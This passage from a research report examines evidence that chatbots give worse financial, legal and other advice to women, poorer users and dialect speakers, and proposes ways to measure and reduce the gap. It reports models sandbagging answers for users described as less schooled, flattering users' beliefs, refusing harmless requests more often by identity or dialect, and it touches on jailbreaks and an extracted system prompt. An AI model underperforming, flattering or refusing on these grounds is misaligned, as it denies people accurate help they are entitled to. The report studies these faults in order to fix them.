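*Y* = *β*_D × (woman wrote the message) + *β*_S × (label says woman) + adjustment for age, income and employment,

where *Y* is the recommended share of risky assets and each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. Demand, *β*_D, was −0.92 percentage points and supply, *β*_S, was −0.54. The total gap was 1.46 points, of which 63% was demand and 37% supply. The equation assumes that the label has the same effect on men's and women's messages, as it does in the invented table. If it mattered more for women's messages, one number for supply would hide that.

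The team did not make this split for financial literacy, and wrote that it was not obvious why a model's advice on the same question would depend on the user's literacy. The biography experiments suggest one possible reason, since Claude 3 Opus answered the same questions less accurately for some users with little schooling. Someone could run a similar test by adding "I know a lot about investing" or "I know very little about investing" to the messages at random.

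Even that test would miss part of the problem, because the method counts only the effect of a stated cue as supply. If a model gives worse advice because a message contains spelling mistakes or plain words, the method counts the difference as demand, since it comes from the message. A large demand share therefore doesn't show that a model treats everyone fairly. To separate wording from content, the researchers would need to rewrite the low scorers' messages in polished English without adding facts, then measure how much of the $45,878 remained.

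Some of the difference may also be reasonable. Choukhmane told Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, that men and women differ in life expectancy and in how risky their incomes are. Women live longer on average, so they arguably need their savings to grow more, which would mean holding more shares. Ideally, a model's answer would include any such assumption behind its advice.

Foltyn and Olsson (2026) found a similar effect of gender labels in *The Worth of a “Wo”*. When they changed only "man" to "woman" in prompts to 33 models, the models advised putting 1.8 percentage points less into share funds. The gap narrowed but did not close when the prompts included more information about the investor. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 chose between three standard portfolios for 1,000 invented investors. Each profile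 included facts such as the investor's income, goals and willingness to take risks, and gender had no significant effect. With only three portfolios to choose from, a difference of one or two points might not have shown up. Still, both results suggest that models rely less on a person's group when they have more information about the person, which would favour users who know what to include.

### Guessing wealth in India

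When a user doesn't mention their savings, the model has to make an assumption. For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) had GPT-4o give financial advice to invented Indian users and estimate each user's wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice. Mahajan collected 31,734 responses for users who differed in gender and in features such as age, schooling, employment, district and caste. GPT-4o is much older than the models in the other financial studies.

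In the set that varied neither district nor caste, GPT-4o's guesses of starting wealth averaged 209,300 rupees for men, 63% more than the 128,300 for women. The median guess was 20,000 rupees for both, so the difference in averages came mainly from some very large guesses, many of them for older people. The average guess was about 699,000 rupees at age 70, compared with under 14,000 at age 25.

When Mahajan added the user's district, the gender gap in total starting resources (wealth, income and savings together) fell from 60% to 2.5%. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it doesn't know where someone lives. However, the users with a district were all young, while the others were up to 70 years old, and the gap was largest at 70, so much of the drop could be due to age. Comparing users of the same age with and without a district would show whether it is.

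The estimates of what users would have after following the advice are more worrying than the guesses about what they started with. In the set without districts, estimated median wealth rose from 20,000 rupees for both men and women to 80,000 for men and 60,000 for women. Among the young users with a district, men and women started with almost equal resources, but GPT-4o predicted that average monthly income would reach 19,800 rupees for men and 16,600 for women. These are the model's predictions, so they don't show how much users would earn by following the advice.

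The evidence on whether the advice itself differed is mixed. In an LLM judge's assessment, GPT-4o more often steered women towards cautious saving, community groups and working from home, and men towards investing and starting a business. A keyword count showed little difference in the topics covered.

GPT-4o also estimated that users in the Scheduled Castes, an official category for groups that have long faced discrimination, would have about 114,000 rupees less in total resources after the advice than users in the General category, which has no such status. When the user's caste was missing, the estimates were close to those for the General category.

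Women and people in the Scheduled Castes have less wealth on average in India, so a low guess may be accurate for the group. But if the model gives a woman with 500,000 rupees in the bank advice meant for someone with almost nothing, she may hear about emergency funds and never about investing. A poor man whom the model assumes to be better off may get advice to invest money he needs for rent.

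## Measuring the gap in products people use

In most studies so far, researchers wrote or edited the requests themselves and sent them to a model outside the product that people use. These studies show what can go wrong, but not how often poorer users get worse help from ChatGPT or Claude in everyday use. The companies behind these products hold millions of real conversations that could be used to look for a gap. Comparing how well requests turned out for users with different incomes would be hard to interpret, though, because richer and poorer people ask for different things.

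### Why group averages mislead

Some tasks are harder than others. Anthropic's *Economic Primitives* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude from November 2025 and had Claude judge whether each had succeeded. Claude judged 78% of requests about everyday life successful, compared with 61% of requests about software. Suppose these rates hold for richer users, and poorer users do three percentage points worse on both kinds of request. Suppose also that software makes up 60% of richer users' requests but 20% of poorer users'.

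| | Everyday life | Software | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer users | 78% | 61% | 67.8% |
| Poorer users | 75% | 58% | 71.6% |

In this example, poorer users get worse help with both tasks, but their overall success rate is almost four points higher because they make fewer hard requests. The shares and the three-point gap are invented, but the survey by Bassignana and colleagues did find that richer people used chatbots more for coding.

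Comparing people doing the same task is fairer. Anthropic's *Learning Curves* (2026) makes this comparison between users with more and less experience of Claude. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when the analysis also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country.

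The remaining lead doesn't prove that practice makes people better at using Claude. Anthropic points out that people who got little from Claude may have left, so the long-term users in the data may partly be those it served well. A comparison by income would have the same problem, because a poorer user who gave up after two bad answers would hardly appear in the records.

Adjustment can also remove part of the gap that the test should measure. If poorer users can't afford a subscription and so use a weaker model, an analysis that adjusts for the model will exclude this difference, even though these users still get worse answers. A company should therefore publish the gap both with and without the adjustment.

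### Replaying real requests

Replay avoids the problem of different tasks by comparing each request with a corrected version of itself:

1. Users agree to donate requests they have already sent, and state their income and schooling.
2. An editor corrects the spelling, punctuation and sentence structure of each request, without adding or removing facts.
3. The product answers both versions several times, in separate conversations.
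4. Graders score the answers without knowing who wrote the request or which version each answer came from.

The editor would change "got a evicton notice yesterday" to "I received an eviction notice yesterday" and keep the ten days and the arrears. If the tenant had never mentioned the arrears, the corrected version would leave them out too. The part of the class gap that comes from form is then

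form gap = average gain from correction for poorer users − average gain from correction for richer users.

If correction raised accuracy by 2 points for poorer users and 0.5 points for richer users, form would account for a gap of 1.5 points. Replay doesn't require a separate estimate of how often each group makes mistakes, as an experiment with artificial typing errors does, because the donated requests already contain the mistakes. Researchers could start with the prompts that Bassignana and colleagues collected, which are labeled by class.

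An answer can reveal to graders which version of the request the model received. In one test by Harvey and colleagues, a reply began by saying there might be "a couple of typos in your question". Graders scoring accuracy should therefore see the corrected request and the answer with such remarks removed, and other graders can judge tone from the full reply. The test also needs a harmless rewording of the request as a baseline.

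Replay doesn't measure the part of the gap that arises when poorer users leave out facts or ask for less, which Choukhmane and colleagues call demand. It is also reliable only for the first message. Later messages respond to the chatbot's earlier answers, so once the first answer changes, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits.

### OpenAI's test with users' names

OpenAI has run the largest published test of this general kind, though it changed users' names instead of their writing. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used 1.1 million English prompts from subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, in late 2023 and early 2024. "First-person fairness" means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone it is assessing, such as a job applicant.

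ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The team could therefore keep a real prompt unchanged and generate answers as if the user were called Ashley or Anthony. They used 30 names to compare women and men, and 320 to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and White users. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, on 66 common tasks and on a random sample of chats.

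To protect privacy, the team removed personal details from the prompts and had GPT-4o do the grading, so that people didn't have to read the private chats. One measure was harmful stereotypes. In one public example, a user asks for projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT suggests teaching projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man, the pair of answers fits a stereotype. Since ChatGPT's answers vary anyway, some pairs will fit it by chance, and about as many will reverse it. The team therefore computed

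net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it.

The team showed GPT-4o both answers but not which name went with each. In early trials where the team did reveal this, GPT-4o labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype.

The net rate for gender was below 0.1% in random chats for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo but stayed below 1% for the other models. GPT-4o also scored GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random prompts for accuracy, completeness, clarity and six other qualities. The scores differed by less than 0.1% between men's and women's names and by at most 0.15% between races, and none of these differences was significant.

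This is good evidence that ChatGPT's answers hardly depended on the user's first name, but much weaker evidence about class. Eloundou and colleagues say their method cannot detect the effects of how people write or what they write about, and they list socioeconomic status among the characteristics they left out. Their prompts also came from paying subscribers, so the poorest users were probably missing.

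A test for class would need a cue other than the user's name. Part of the test could keep the existing method and replace the name with a stored fact about schooling or income. The team tried something similar by comparing profiles such as "I'm a Muslim. I live in Canada." with "I live in Canada." A test for class could replace "I'm a Muslim" with "I left school at twelve." The other part of the test would have to change the writing itself, as in replay.

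The way a product presents a stored fact to the model matters. ChatGPT's instructions described the user's profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests and told the model to mention it only when it was directly related. Names stored through the memory feature produced about twice the stereotype rate of names in these profiles. The MIT researchers just put Jimmy's biography before the question, which may have given it more influence than it would have had in ChatGPT. A test of class should therefore store the fact the same way the product does.

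A test for class would also need to measure different outcomes. It should count refusals, wrong answers and missing facts, because a grader looking for stereotypes would miss an answer that leaves out the tenant's right to a court hearing.

### Auditing a live product from outside

Outside researchers usually can't replay a company's conversations, but they can use its product. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app. They took questions that Amazon had suggested or shoppers had asked, and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made each version, and the standard-English original, progressively less tidy by putting it in lower case, then removing punctuation, then adding typing errors. This gave 720 prompts, which they entered by hand from a new account, clearing the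 chat history each time.

Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard English. It was also significantly more likely to ask for clarification or say it lacked information when the prompt was in Indian or Singaporean English. Typing errors made the gaps larger. For example, Rufus took "olde TVs", a mistyping of OLED TVs, to mean televisions with a vintage look.

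Leaving out the verb "to be" caused many of Rufus's errors on questions about a product. Rufus got 25 of 36 prompts wrong when the verb was missing, compared with 6 of 108 when it was included. Asked "This jacket machine washable?" instead of "Is this jacket machine washable?", it searched for other jackets rather than answering.

Leaving out the verb is standard in African American and Singaporean English, but many other people do it when they type quickly into a search box. Rufus may therefore have failed because it treated a phrase without a verb as a search, not because it recognised a dialect. Either way, speakers of these dialects would run into the problem more often, and Amazon could fix it without knowing who they are. The 36 prompts appear to be versions of only a few questions, so the failure rate for other questions could be quite different.

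The program also changed prompts more for some dialects than for others. It had many more features to apply for Appalachian English than for Chicano English, and it left some Chicano English prompts identical to the originals. A smaller gap for Chicano English may therefore mean only that the program changed those prompts less. Harvey and colleagues caution that prompts made by a program can reveal bias against a kind of text, but not against the people who write that way.

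Entering prompts by hand is slow, so the team also built an imitation of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and instructions that someone claimed to have extracted from the real Rufus. The imitation matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether to ask for clarification or say it didn't know, but two systems that rarely do either would match that often anyway. The imitation also had no access to Amazon's products, so the team couldn't use it to test accuracy, which matters most to shoppers.

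### Testing real accounts

Most regular users have an account history, which a new account lacks. To see what difference this makes, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users through Prolific. Each participant logged in to their own account, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no account or history.

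Answers varied much more in real accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the model named Tesla 93% of the time without an account and 35% of the time in real accounts. On one multiple-choice medical question, it gave all four possible answers across the real accounts, including some it never gave without an account. The researchers chose questions whose answers already varied, so these results don't show how often an account's history changes an answer in general.

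Part of the difference may also come from the instructions that ChatGPT and Gemini add to every conversation, which a model used without an account doesn't receive. Participants could help separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of their history by asking each question twice, once in a normal chat and once in a temporary one that ignores that history.

Wang and colleagues also simulated users by adding either old conversations or an invented profile to each prompt. For each of ten simulated users, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower on a 514-question test than it did without the added text. Invented profiles tended to make recommendations vary more than they did in real accounts. If the same is true of accuracy, experiments with profiles such as Jimmy's will overstate the effect on real users.

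The participants were Black and White women and men in equal numbers, and the team did not recruit by class. A similar study could recruit people by income and schooling and have them all paste in the same questions, which would have known answers. Any gap would then come from what the product had stored about them, not from how they wrote. To also measure the effect of their writing, researchers could describe an eviction to participants and have them ask about it in their own words.

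### Sophisticated prompts and sophisticated answers

Anthropic's *Economic Primitives* used Claude to estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's prompt and Claude's answer to it, then averaged the estimates by country and US state. The averages for prompts and answers were very strongly correlated, at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states.

Much of the correlation between the sophistication of prompts and answers could come from the subjects people ask about. Prompts and answers about software both took about 13.8 years of schooling to understand, while those about everyday life took between 9.1 and 9.4. A state with many programmers would therefore score high on both even if the way people wrote had no effect on Claude's answers. So the correlation doesn't establish Anthropic's conclusion that Claude tends to give sophisticated answers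 only to sophisticated prompts, or its suggestion that the way people prompt determines how effective Claude can be.

A correlation also measures how closely two quantities move together, not how much one changes with the other. If each extra year of schooling in the prompts went with only one extra month in the answers, the correlation could still be nearly perfect. And these are averages for whole countries and states, so they can't show how the answers compare for two people in the same town.

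An answer that is easier to read isn't necessarily worse. Claude's success rate fell slightly as requests became more sophisticated, from 70% for tasks that needed less than a high school education to 66% for college-level ones. Researchers need matched prompts to find a quality gap. Xu and colleagues used them and found a small loss of quality in answers to health questions.

### How many conversations a test needs

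Rare failures require large samples. Suppose a chatbot refuses 3% of poorer users' requests and 2% of richer users'. A company wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of conversations needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates,

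*n* = 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800.

The test therefore needs about 7,600 conversations in total. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

Pairing can reduce the number. In a replay, the chatbot answers the same request in its original and corrected versions, and many requests will get a refusal both times or neither time because of their subject. Only requests with a refusal in exactly one version reveal anything about the writing. If *D* is the share of such requests, the number of requests needed is roughly

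*n* = 7.84 × *D* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Suppose the chatbot refuses 1.8% of requests in both versions, 1.2% only in the original and 0.2% only in the corrected version. The overall rates are still 3% and 2%, but *D* is 1.4%, so about 1,100 requests are enough. Sending each one twice takes 2,200 conversations instead of 7,600. If refusals of the two versions were unrelated, *D* would be about 4.9% and pairing would not reduce the number of conversations.

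These figures assume that each conversation comes from a different person. Someone who asks about a sensitive subject once may ask about it again, so 20 conversations from one user contain less information than 20 from different users. If refusals for the same user have a correlation of 0.05, a test with 20 conversations per user needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many conversations.

### Finding out who is poor

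To compare users by class, a company needs to know their class, which most users have never stated. The company could train a model to guess it from their conversations. But many people would object to a chatbot company recording how poor they seem, and the company could later use the guesses for advertising or pricing.

Guessing which users are poorer would also make the gap harder to detect. Suppose 70% of the users labelled poorer really are poorer, and 70% of those labelled richer really are richer. True refusal rates of 3% and 2% would then appear as 2.7% and 2.3%. The measured gap would be less than half the real one, and detecting it would take about 24,000 conversations per group instead of 3,800. If the model's guesses were no better than chance, as Kimi K2.6's were for education, the measured gap would disappear.

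Asking a few thousand volunteers about their income and schooling would be better than guessing for millions of users, because the answers would be more informative and volunteers can refuse or withdraw. The volunteers may differ from other users, but the company can at least check how they differ in age, location and use of the product. An independent research group could hold the answers about income and give the company only totals. In Anthropic's analysis by location, the system already discards any category with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts, which limits what the company can see about small groups.

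### Who judges the answers

Grading thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so companies will want to use LLM judges. How well these judges agree with people depends on what they are judging. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the average ratings of paid crowdworkers at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users, and 0.48 for which of two answers used simpler language. A test for class bias would depend heavily on judgements about simplicity, because it has to distinguish an answer in simpler language from one that contains less information.

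LLM judges are also unreliable at predicting what individual users want. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four of them on research reports tailored to particular readers. None predicted readers' satisfaction better than always guessing the most common answer. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, collected 550 conversations from real people to study the same kind of problem. According to a summary by the Language Interaction Lab (2026), LLM judges rated personalised answers highly, but real users' views did not support those ratings. The lab's example of misplaced personalisation is recommending a computer-themed holiday to someone who once mentioned being a software developer.

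A judge might also prefer polished prose. If a chatbot gave the second tenant a plainly worded answer with all the same facts, such a judge would report a quality gap that didn't exist. Researchers can check for this by rewriting some good answers in plain words and seeing whether the scores fall. They can also have the judge check each answer against a list of necessary facts instead of giving an overall score.

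User ratings can't replace these checks. If a model kindly and clearly tells a tenant to move out within ten days, the tenant may give the answer a thumbs up because they don't know that only a court can order them out. A user with a lawyer in the family is more likely to discover the mistake and complain. Poorer users could therefore report equal or even higher satisfaction while getting worse answers.

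Zhou and colleagues point out that after a poor first answer, users need extra messages, time and effort to get what others got at once. Looking only at how a conversation ends can miss this. If the first tenant learns about the court hearing immediately and the second learns about it after five messages, both conversations count as successes. But the number of messages alone is not a good measure of the extra effort, since experienced Claude users exchanged more messages and also succeeded more often. A better measure would count the times a user had to repeat a question, correct a misunderstanding or give up.

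### A measurement plan

A company could combine these methods in one study, with an outside research group holding the information about class:

1. Recruit 1,000 poorer and 1,000 richer users, defined by household income, and record their schooling separately. Recruit some of them by post and through libraries and advice centres, because online panels miss people who struggle with forms.
2. Ask each person to donate five recent requests and to remove anything they don't want to share. This gives 5,000 requests per group. With the correlation of 0.05 from the earlier example, five requests per person raise the 3,800 needed to about 4,600, so the sample is large enough to detect refusal rates of 3% and 2%.
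3. Replay each request in its original form, with its form corrected and with a harmless rewording. Repeat the original with a stored note that the user left school early, and again with a note that they have a degree. Use the live product's own instructions and memory, and run every version several times.
4. Count open refusals and evasions for all requests. For a random sample about health, law, benefits and debt, have experts list the facts that a good answer must contain, then have graders check the answers against the list without knowing the version or the user's class. Ask people from both income groups to rate the tone.
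5. Have the same participants put ten questions with known answers to their own accounts, in both normal and temporary chats. Then describe an eviction to them, let them ask for help in their own words, and record what they decide to do and how many times they have to correct the chatbot.
6. Before looking at the results, choose one main outcome and the size of gap that would require a fix. Publish the overall gap, the part that comes from form and the part that comes from stored information, along with the margins of error.
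7. Repeat the replay for each new model and publish the results in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. According to Eloundou and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-4o in 2024 already considered how accurately the model recognised speech from different demographic groups.
8. Test every proposed fix on each group separately. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, a pilot with only seven users, making a health chatbot rely more on its tools raised the estimated average rating but made the results worse for some users with low health literacy.

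## Where the gap arises in training, and what reduces it

Developers train a chatbot in stages, any of which could favour people who write standard English. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example answers. In preference training, it learns which of two answers people prefer, and it learns from some of these preferences to refuse dangerous requests. Most of the research is about African American English, and hardly any of it covers income or schooling.

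### Pretraining data

Developers take most pretraining text from the web and use automatic filters to remove pages that seem offensive or badly written. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 public collections of pretraining text for African American English. A classifier labelled 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in most collections as African American English, and 0.0009% in a collection limited to educational pages.

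These percentages describe what the collections contain, but the paper's counts also allow an estimate of how much one filter removed. The collection C4 leaves out pages that contain any word on a banned list. Without the list, C4 has 395 million documents, of which the classifier labelled 447,032 as African American English. With the list, it has 365 million documents, of which 280,604 have that label. The list therefore removed about 37% of the documents labelled as African American English, but only about 8% of all documents.

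Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, and 13 were more likely to remove text that a classifier had labelled as African American English than text it had labelled as standard. This result may overstate the bias, because the classifier makes many mistakes. When three native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts with the lowest confidence scores and only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a good filter should remove. The filter test used only texts with confidence scores of at least 80%.

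Some of the text that did contain dialect features was also a poor sample of how people write. The native speakers thought 51% of it was unlikely to come from a native speaker. It included advertising by companies imitating the dialect. Song lyrics were common in the wider set of texts the classifier picked out.

The banned-word list also changed which features of the dialect remained. Sentences without the verb "to be", the construction that confused Amazon's Rufus, became much less common. Deas and colleagues suggest that such changes may affect some speakers, such as working-class ones, more than others. They did not test whether the changes make models' answers worse for anyone.

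*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared how well language models predict the text of reasoning problems written in standard and African American English. Nine models that had only been pretrained predicted the dialect versions less accurately, with an average loss (a measure of prediction error) 0.56 higher. On average, they gave each piece of the dialect text about 43% less probability than each piece of the standard text, since e^−0.56 ≈ 0.57.

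Yang also compared how each text would change a model's internal weights if the model trained on it. On a scale where 1 means the same direction of change, the two versions of one problem scored 0.35, while two unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57. So training on a problem in one dialect may teach a model less about the same problem in the other dialect than expected. But the unrelated problems came from the same test, and their similar format may have raised their score.

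A simpler possible explanation is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces before a model reads it. Tokenizers tend to split African American English into slightly more pieces. But when Yang made nine chatbots read the problems one character at a time, the accuracy gap between dialects grew in five and shrank in four, so the splitting doesn't seem to explain the gap. African American English lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average, while random typing errors or translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Yang also found a gap in GPT-5.5, so the problem isn't confined to old or small models.

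Yang did not train any models, so the study can't show that a shortage of dialect text caused the gap. Researchers could test this by training two small models on text collections that differ only in how much dialect they contain, then giving both models the same questions.

Developers could try to reduce the gap by changing the filters or adding dialect text to the training data. Most of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations in African American English than tweets or lyrics, but few such transcripts are available online. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes continued pretraining of three small models on a collection covering 18 varieties of English. Deas and colleagues warn that adding text without involving the dialect's speakers could invade their privacy or teach a model to caricature them.

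### The people who rate answers

Perez and colleagues suspected that sandbagging arises partly because raters reward answers that match their beliefs. A model could learn that agreeing with people earns high ratings, and so repeat a popular myth to someone whose biography suggests they believe it.

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Researchers would need to record whether raters believe a set of common misconceptions, then train one model on ratings from people who do and another on ratings from people who don't. If the hypothesis is right, the first model should show a larger accuracy gap between biographies that describe little schooling and those that describe a lot.

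Raters might also mark an answer down because of its dialect. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) note in *Rejected Dialects* that people who don't speak African American English often hear it as offensive, and that such attitudes have affected how people label hate speech. They add that developers publish little about who their raters are. It is plausible that raters' prejudices enter the data, but this too is untested.

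Raters also see few prompts written in dialect. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, searched the preference data used to train two open models and found dialect features in only 0.81% and 0.64% of the prompts. Recruiting more varied raters would do little for dialect speakers if the raters still saw almost no prompts written in dialect.

### Reward models

Companies can't ask people to rate every answer a chatbot gives during training, so many train a reward model to predict the ratings. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard mathematical account, the chatbot ends up giving answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

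P(*y* | *x*) ∝ P₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β),

where P₀ is the probability before this training, *r* is the reward model's score and β sets how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behaviour.

A small scoring error can have a large effect. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to tell the second tenant about the court hearing or to tell them to pack, but the reward model scores the advice to pack half a point higher because of the misspellings. If β is 0.25, training makes the wrong answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the right one, and the tenant gets it 88% of the time.

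Training depends only on the difference in reward scores between answers to the same prompt. If the reward model took half a point off every answer to a misspelled prompt, right and wrong answers would lose the same amount and the chatbot would behave as before.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rule-based programs to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. The reward models picked the better answer 78% of the time in standard English and 74% in the dialect. All 17 did worse in the dialect, 12 of them significantly.

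However, the study translated the answers as well as the prompts into dialect, and chatbots usually reply in standard English. The four-point loss may therefore come partly from the dialect in the answers, which a reward model would rarely see in practice. The study doesn't report the reward models' accuracy when only the prompt was in dialect, which is the figure that matters most for the tenant.

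All 17 reward models scored standard-English answers higher even when the prompt was in African American English, so training a chatbot with them would teach it to reply in standard English. When Mire and colleagues replaced the artificial translations with human-written texts, mostly tweets without a prompt, six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no clear difference. Much of the apparent bias against dialect may therefore come from the translations.

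Yang's results are also evidence against a uniform penalty for African American English. Ten reward models scored the same correct answers to problems written in standard English and in African American English. They tended to favour standard English for algorithm problems and African American English for logic and planning, and all the differences were small. Yang didn't compare these scores with scores for wrong answers, so the study can't show whether a chatbot would learn to make more mistakes.

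### Which stage makes replies standard

Kou and colleagues followed ten families of open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They gave the models 287 requests in several varieties of English and measured how far the replies moved towards the user's variety. A score of 0 means the replies didn't differ across varieties, and 1 means they differed as much as the requests did.

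For OLMo 2 7B, a fully open model, the score for British spelling was 0.171 after pretraining, 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference training. For African American English, it was only 0.022 after pretraining and nearly zero after supervised fine-tuning. The model could still use the dialect when asked to, so training had changed its default behavior more than its ability to use the dialect.

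The researchers also measured how much more likely preference training made replies that matched the user's variety of English. In all ten model families, training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish. The researchers chose this analysis after registering their plans. Their planned analysis showed a difference in the same direction in nine families but gave a clear result in only two.

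To reverse the pattern, Kou and colleagues added pairs of answers to the training data of a small OLMo model, with the preferred answer in each pair using the user's dialect. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on the model's score on dialect features it hadn't trained on. Adding 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, raised that score by 0.043 on average. However, the model also began using dialect with people who had written in standard English, and in one run it used Singlish features at more than nine times the user's rate.

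The team then designed pairs that discouraged the model from using too little or too much of a user's dialect, or any dialect with users who write standard English. With these pairs, the model matched dialect users more closely, with no detectable increase in dialect for other users, and it followed instructions as well as before.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports larger gains from activation steering, the technique Chen and colleagues used to change a model's guess about class, than from fine-tuning. The team calculated the average difference between a model's activations for tweets in the two dialects, then added it to the activations as the model ran. Microsoft's Phi-4 originally chose the matching ending for 39% of tweets in African American English. Fine-tuning on matched endings raised this to 45%, and steering raised it to 58%. Across six models, steering added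 18 to 24 percentage points and fine-tuning added 6 to 12.

Steering also made the models more consistent when labelling a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Phi-4 gave the two versions of a tweet the same label 74% of the time before steering and 86% after. This consistency matters more to the tenant than the dialect of the reply. But a model can give both versions the same wrong label, and the study didn't test whether steered models gave better advice. Steering changed the models' scores on general knowledge and maths by at most 2.5 points.

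### Safety training

Haq and Saldías found that Gemma refused a user who said he was Black more often than one who said he was White. They suggest that safety training makes models react to identity words even in harmless requests. Researchers could test this by comparing versions of a model from before and after safety training, as Kou and colleagues did for dialect.

Two examples from Mire and colleagues show how a reward model could teach a chatbot to refuse too much or too little. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, one reward model scored a kind, useful answer above a refusal when both were in standard English, but scored the refusal higher when both were in dialect. Another favored withholding a partner's phone PIN when the answers were in standard English and revealing it when they were in dialect. These are isolated cases, but they suggest that loosening safety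 rules for everyone would be a poor remedy. It would be better to train the chatbot to treat the same request alike, whoever sends it and however they write it.

### Training for consistency

Consistency training shows a model two versions of a prompt and penalises it for answering them differently. In its simplest form,

total loss = task loss + λ × distance between the two answers,

where the task loss is lower for better answers and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total.

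In the eviction example, suppose the model mentions the court hearing with probability 0.9 when the message is in standard English and 0.6 when it is misspelled. Suppose also that the task loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the two messages, the distance is the difference between the two probabilities, and λ is 1.

| | Standard message | Misspelled message | Task loss | Distance | Total loss |
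|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.308 | 0.3 | 0.608 |
| Second answer improves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| First answer gets worse | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |

The best outcome is to improve the second tenant's answer. But making the first tenant's answer worse also reduces the total loss, from 0.608 to 0.511, and a model that can't easily improve the second answer may worsen the first instead. With these numbers, worsening the first answer reduces the total whenever λ is above about 0.68. Without a task loss, training would not favor two good answers over two bad ones. A developer should therefore check the accuracy for each group, not just the gap between them.

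A distance measure that compares wording will penalise a plainer answer even if it contains all the same facts. For the tenants, the measure should compare facts, options and recommended actions.

Another version of the method avoids making the better answer worse by fixing it in advance. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets out its loss. The model first answers a clean prompt, giving answer *y*, and then trains to give the same answer to each altered prompt *x*:

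loss = −Σ log P(*y* | *x*).

Here the clean prompt would be the first tenant's message, and the second tenant would get the same answer as the first, including any mistakes.

Researchers have mostly used this method to stop models flattering users or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety rules). *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares it with a version that matches the model's internal activations instead of its answers. Matching answers protected better against jailbreaks, but matching activations barely changed how often models refused harmless requests. For poorer users, avoiding needless refusals may matter more than resisting jailbreaks.

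The closest parallel to dialect is translation. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond consistently to the same prompt in 26 languages. Their method, which includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, made the models significantly more consistent. A similar method might make models respond consistently to misspelled and corrected versions of a message, which differ much less than two languages do.

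*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows that consistency training can make a model's existing faults worse. The training may also remove useful tailoring. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that models learn to follow cues less without learning which ones matter. A tenant who says they are on benefits should hear about free legal aid, so the training data needs pairs in which the answer should change as well as pairs in which it shouldn't.

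### A test on dialect

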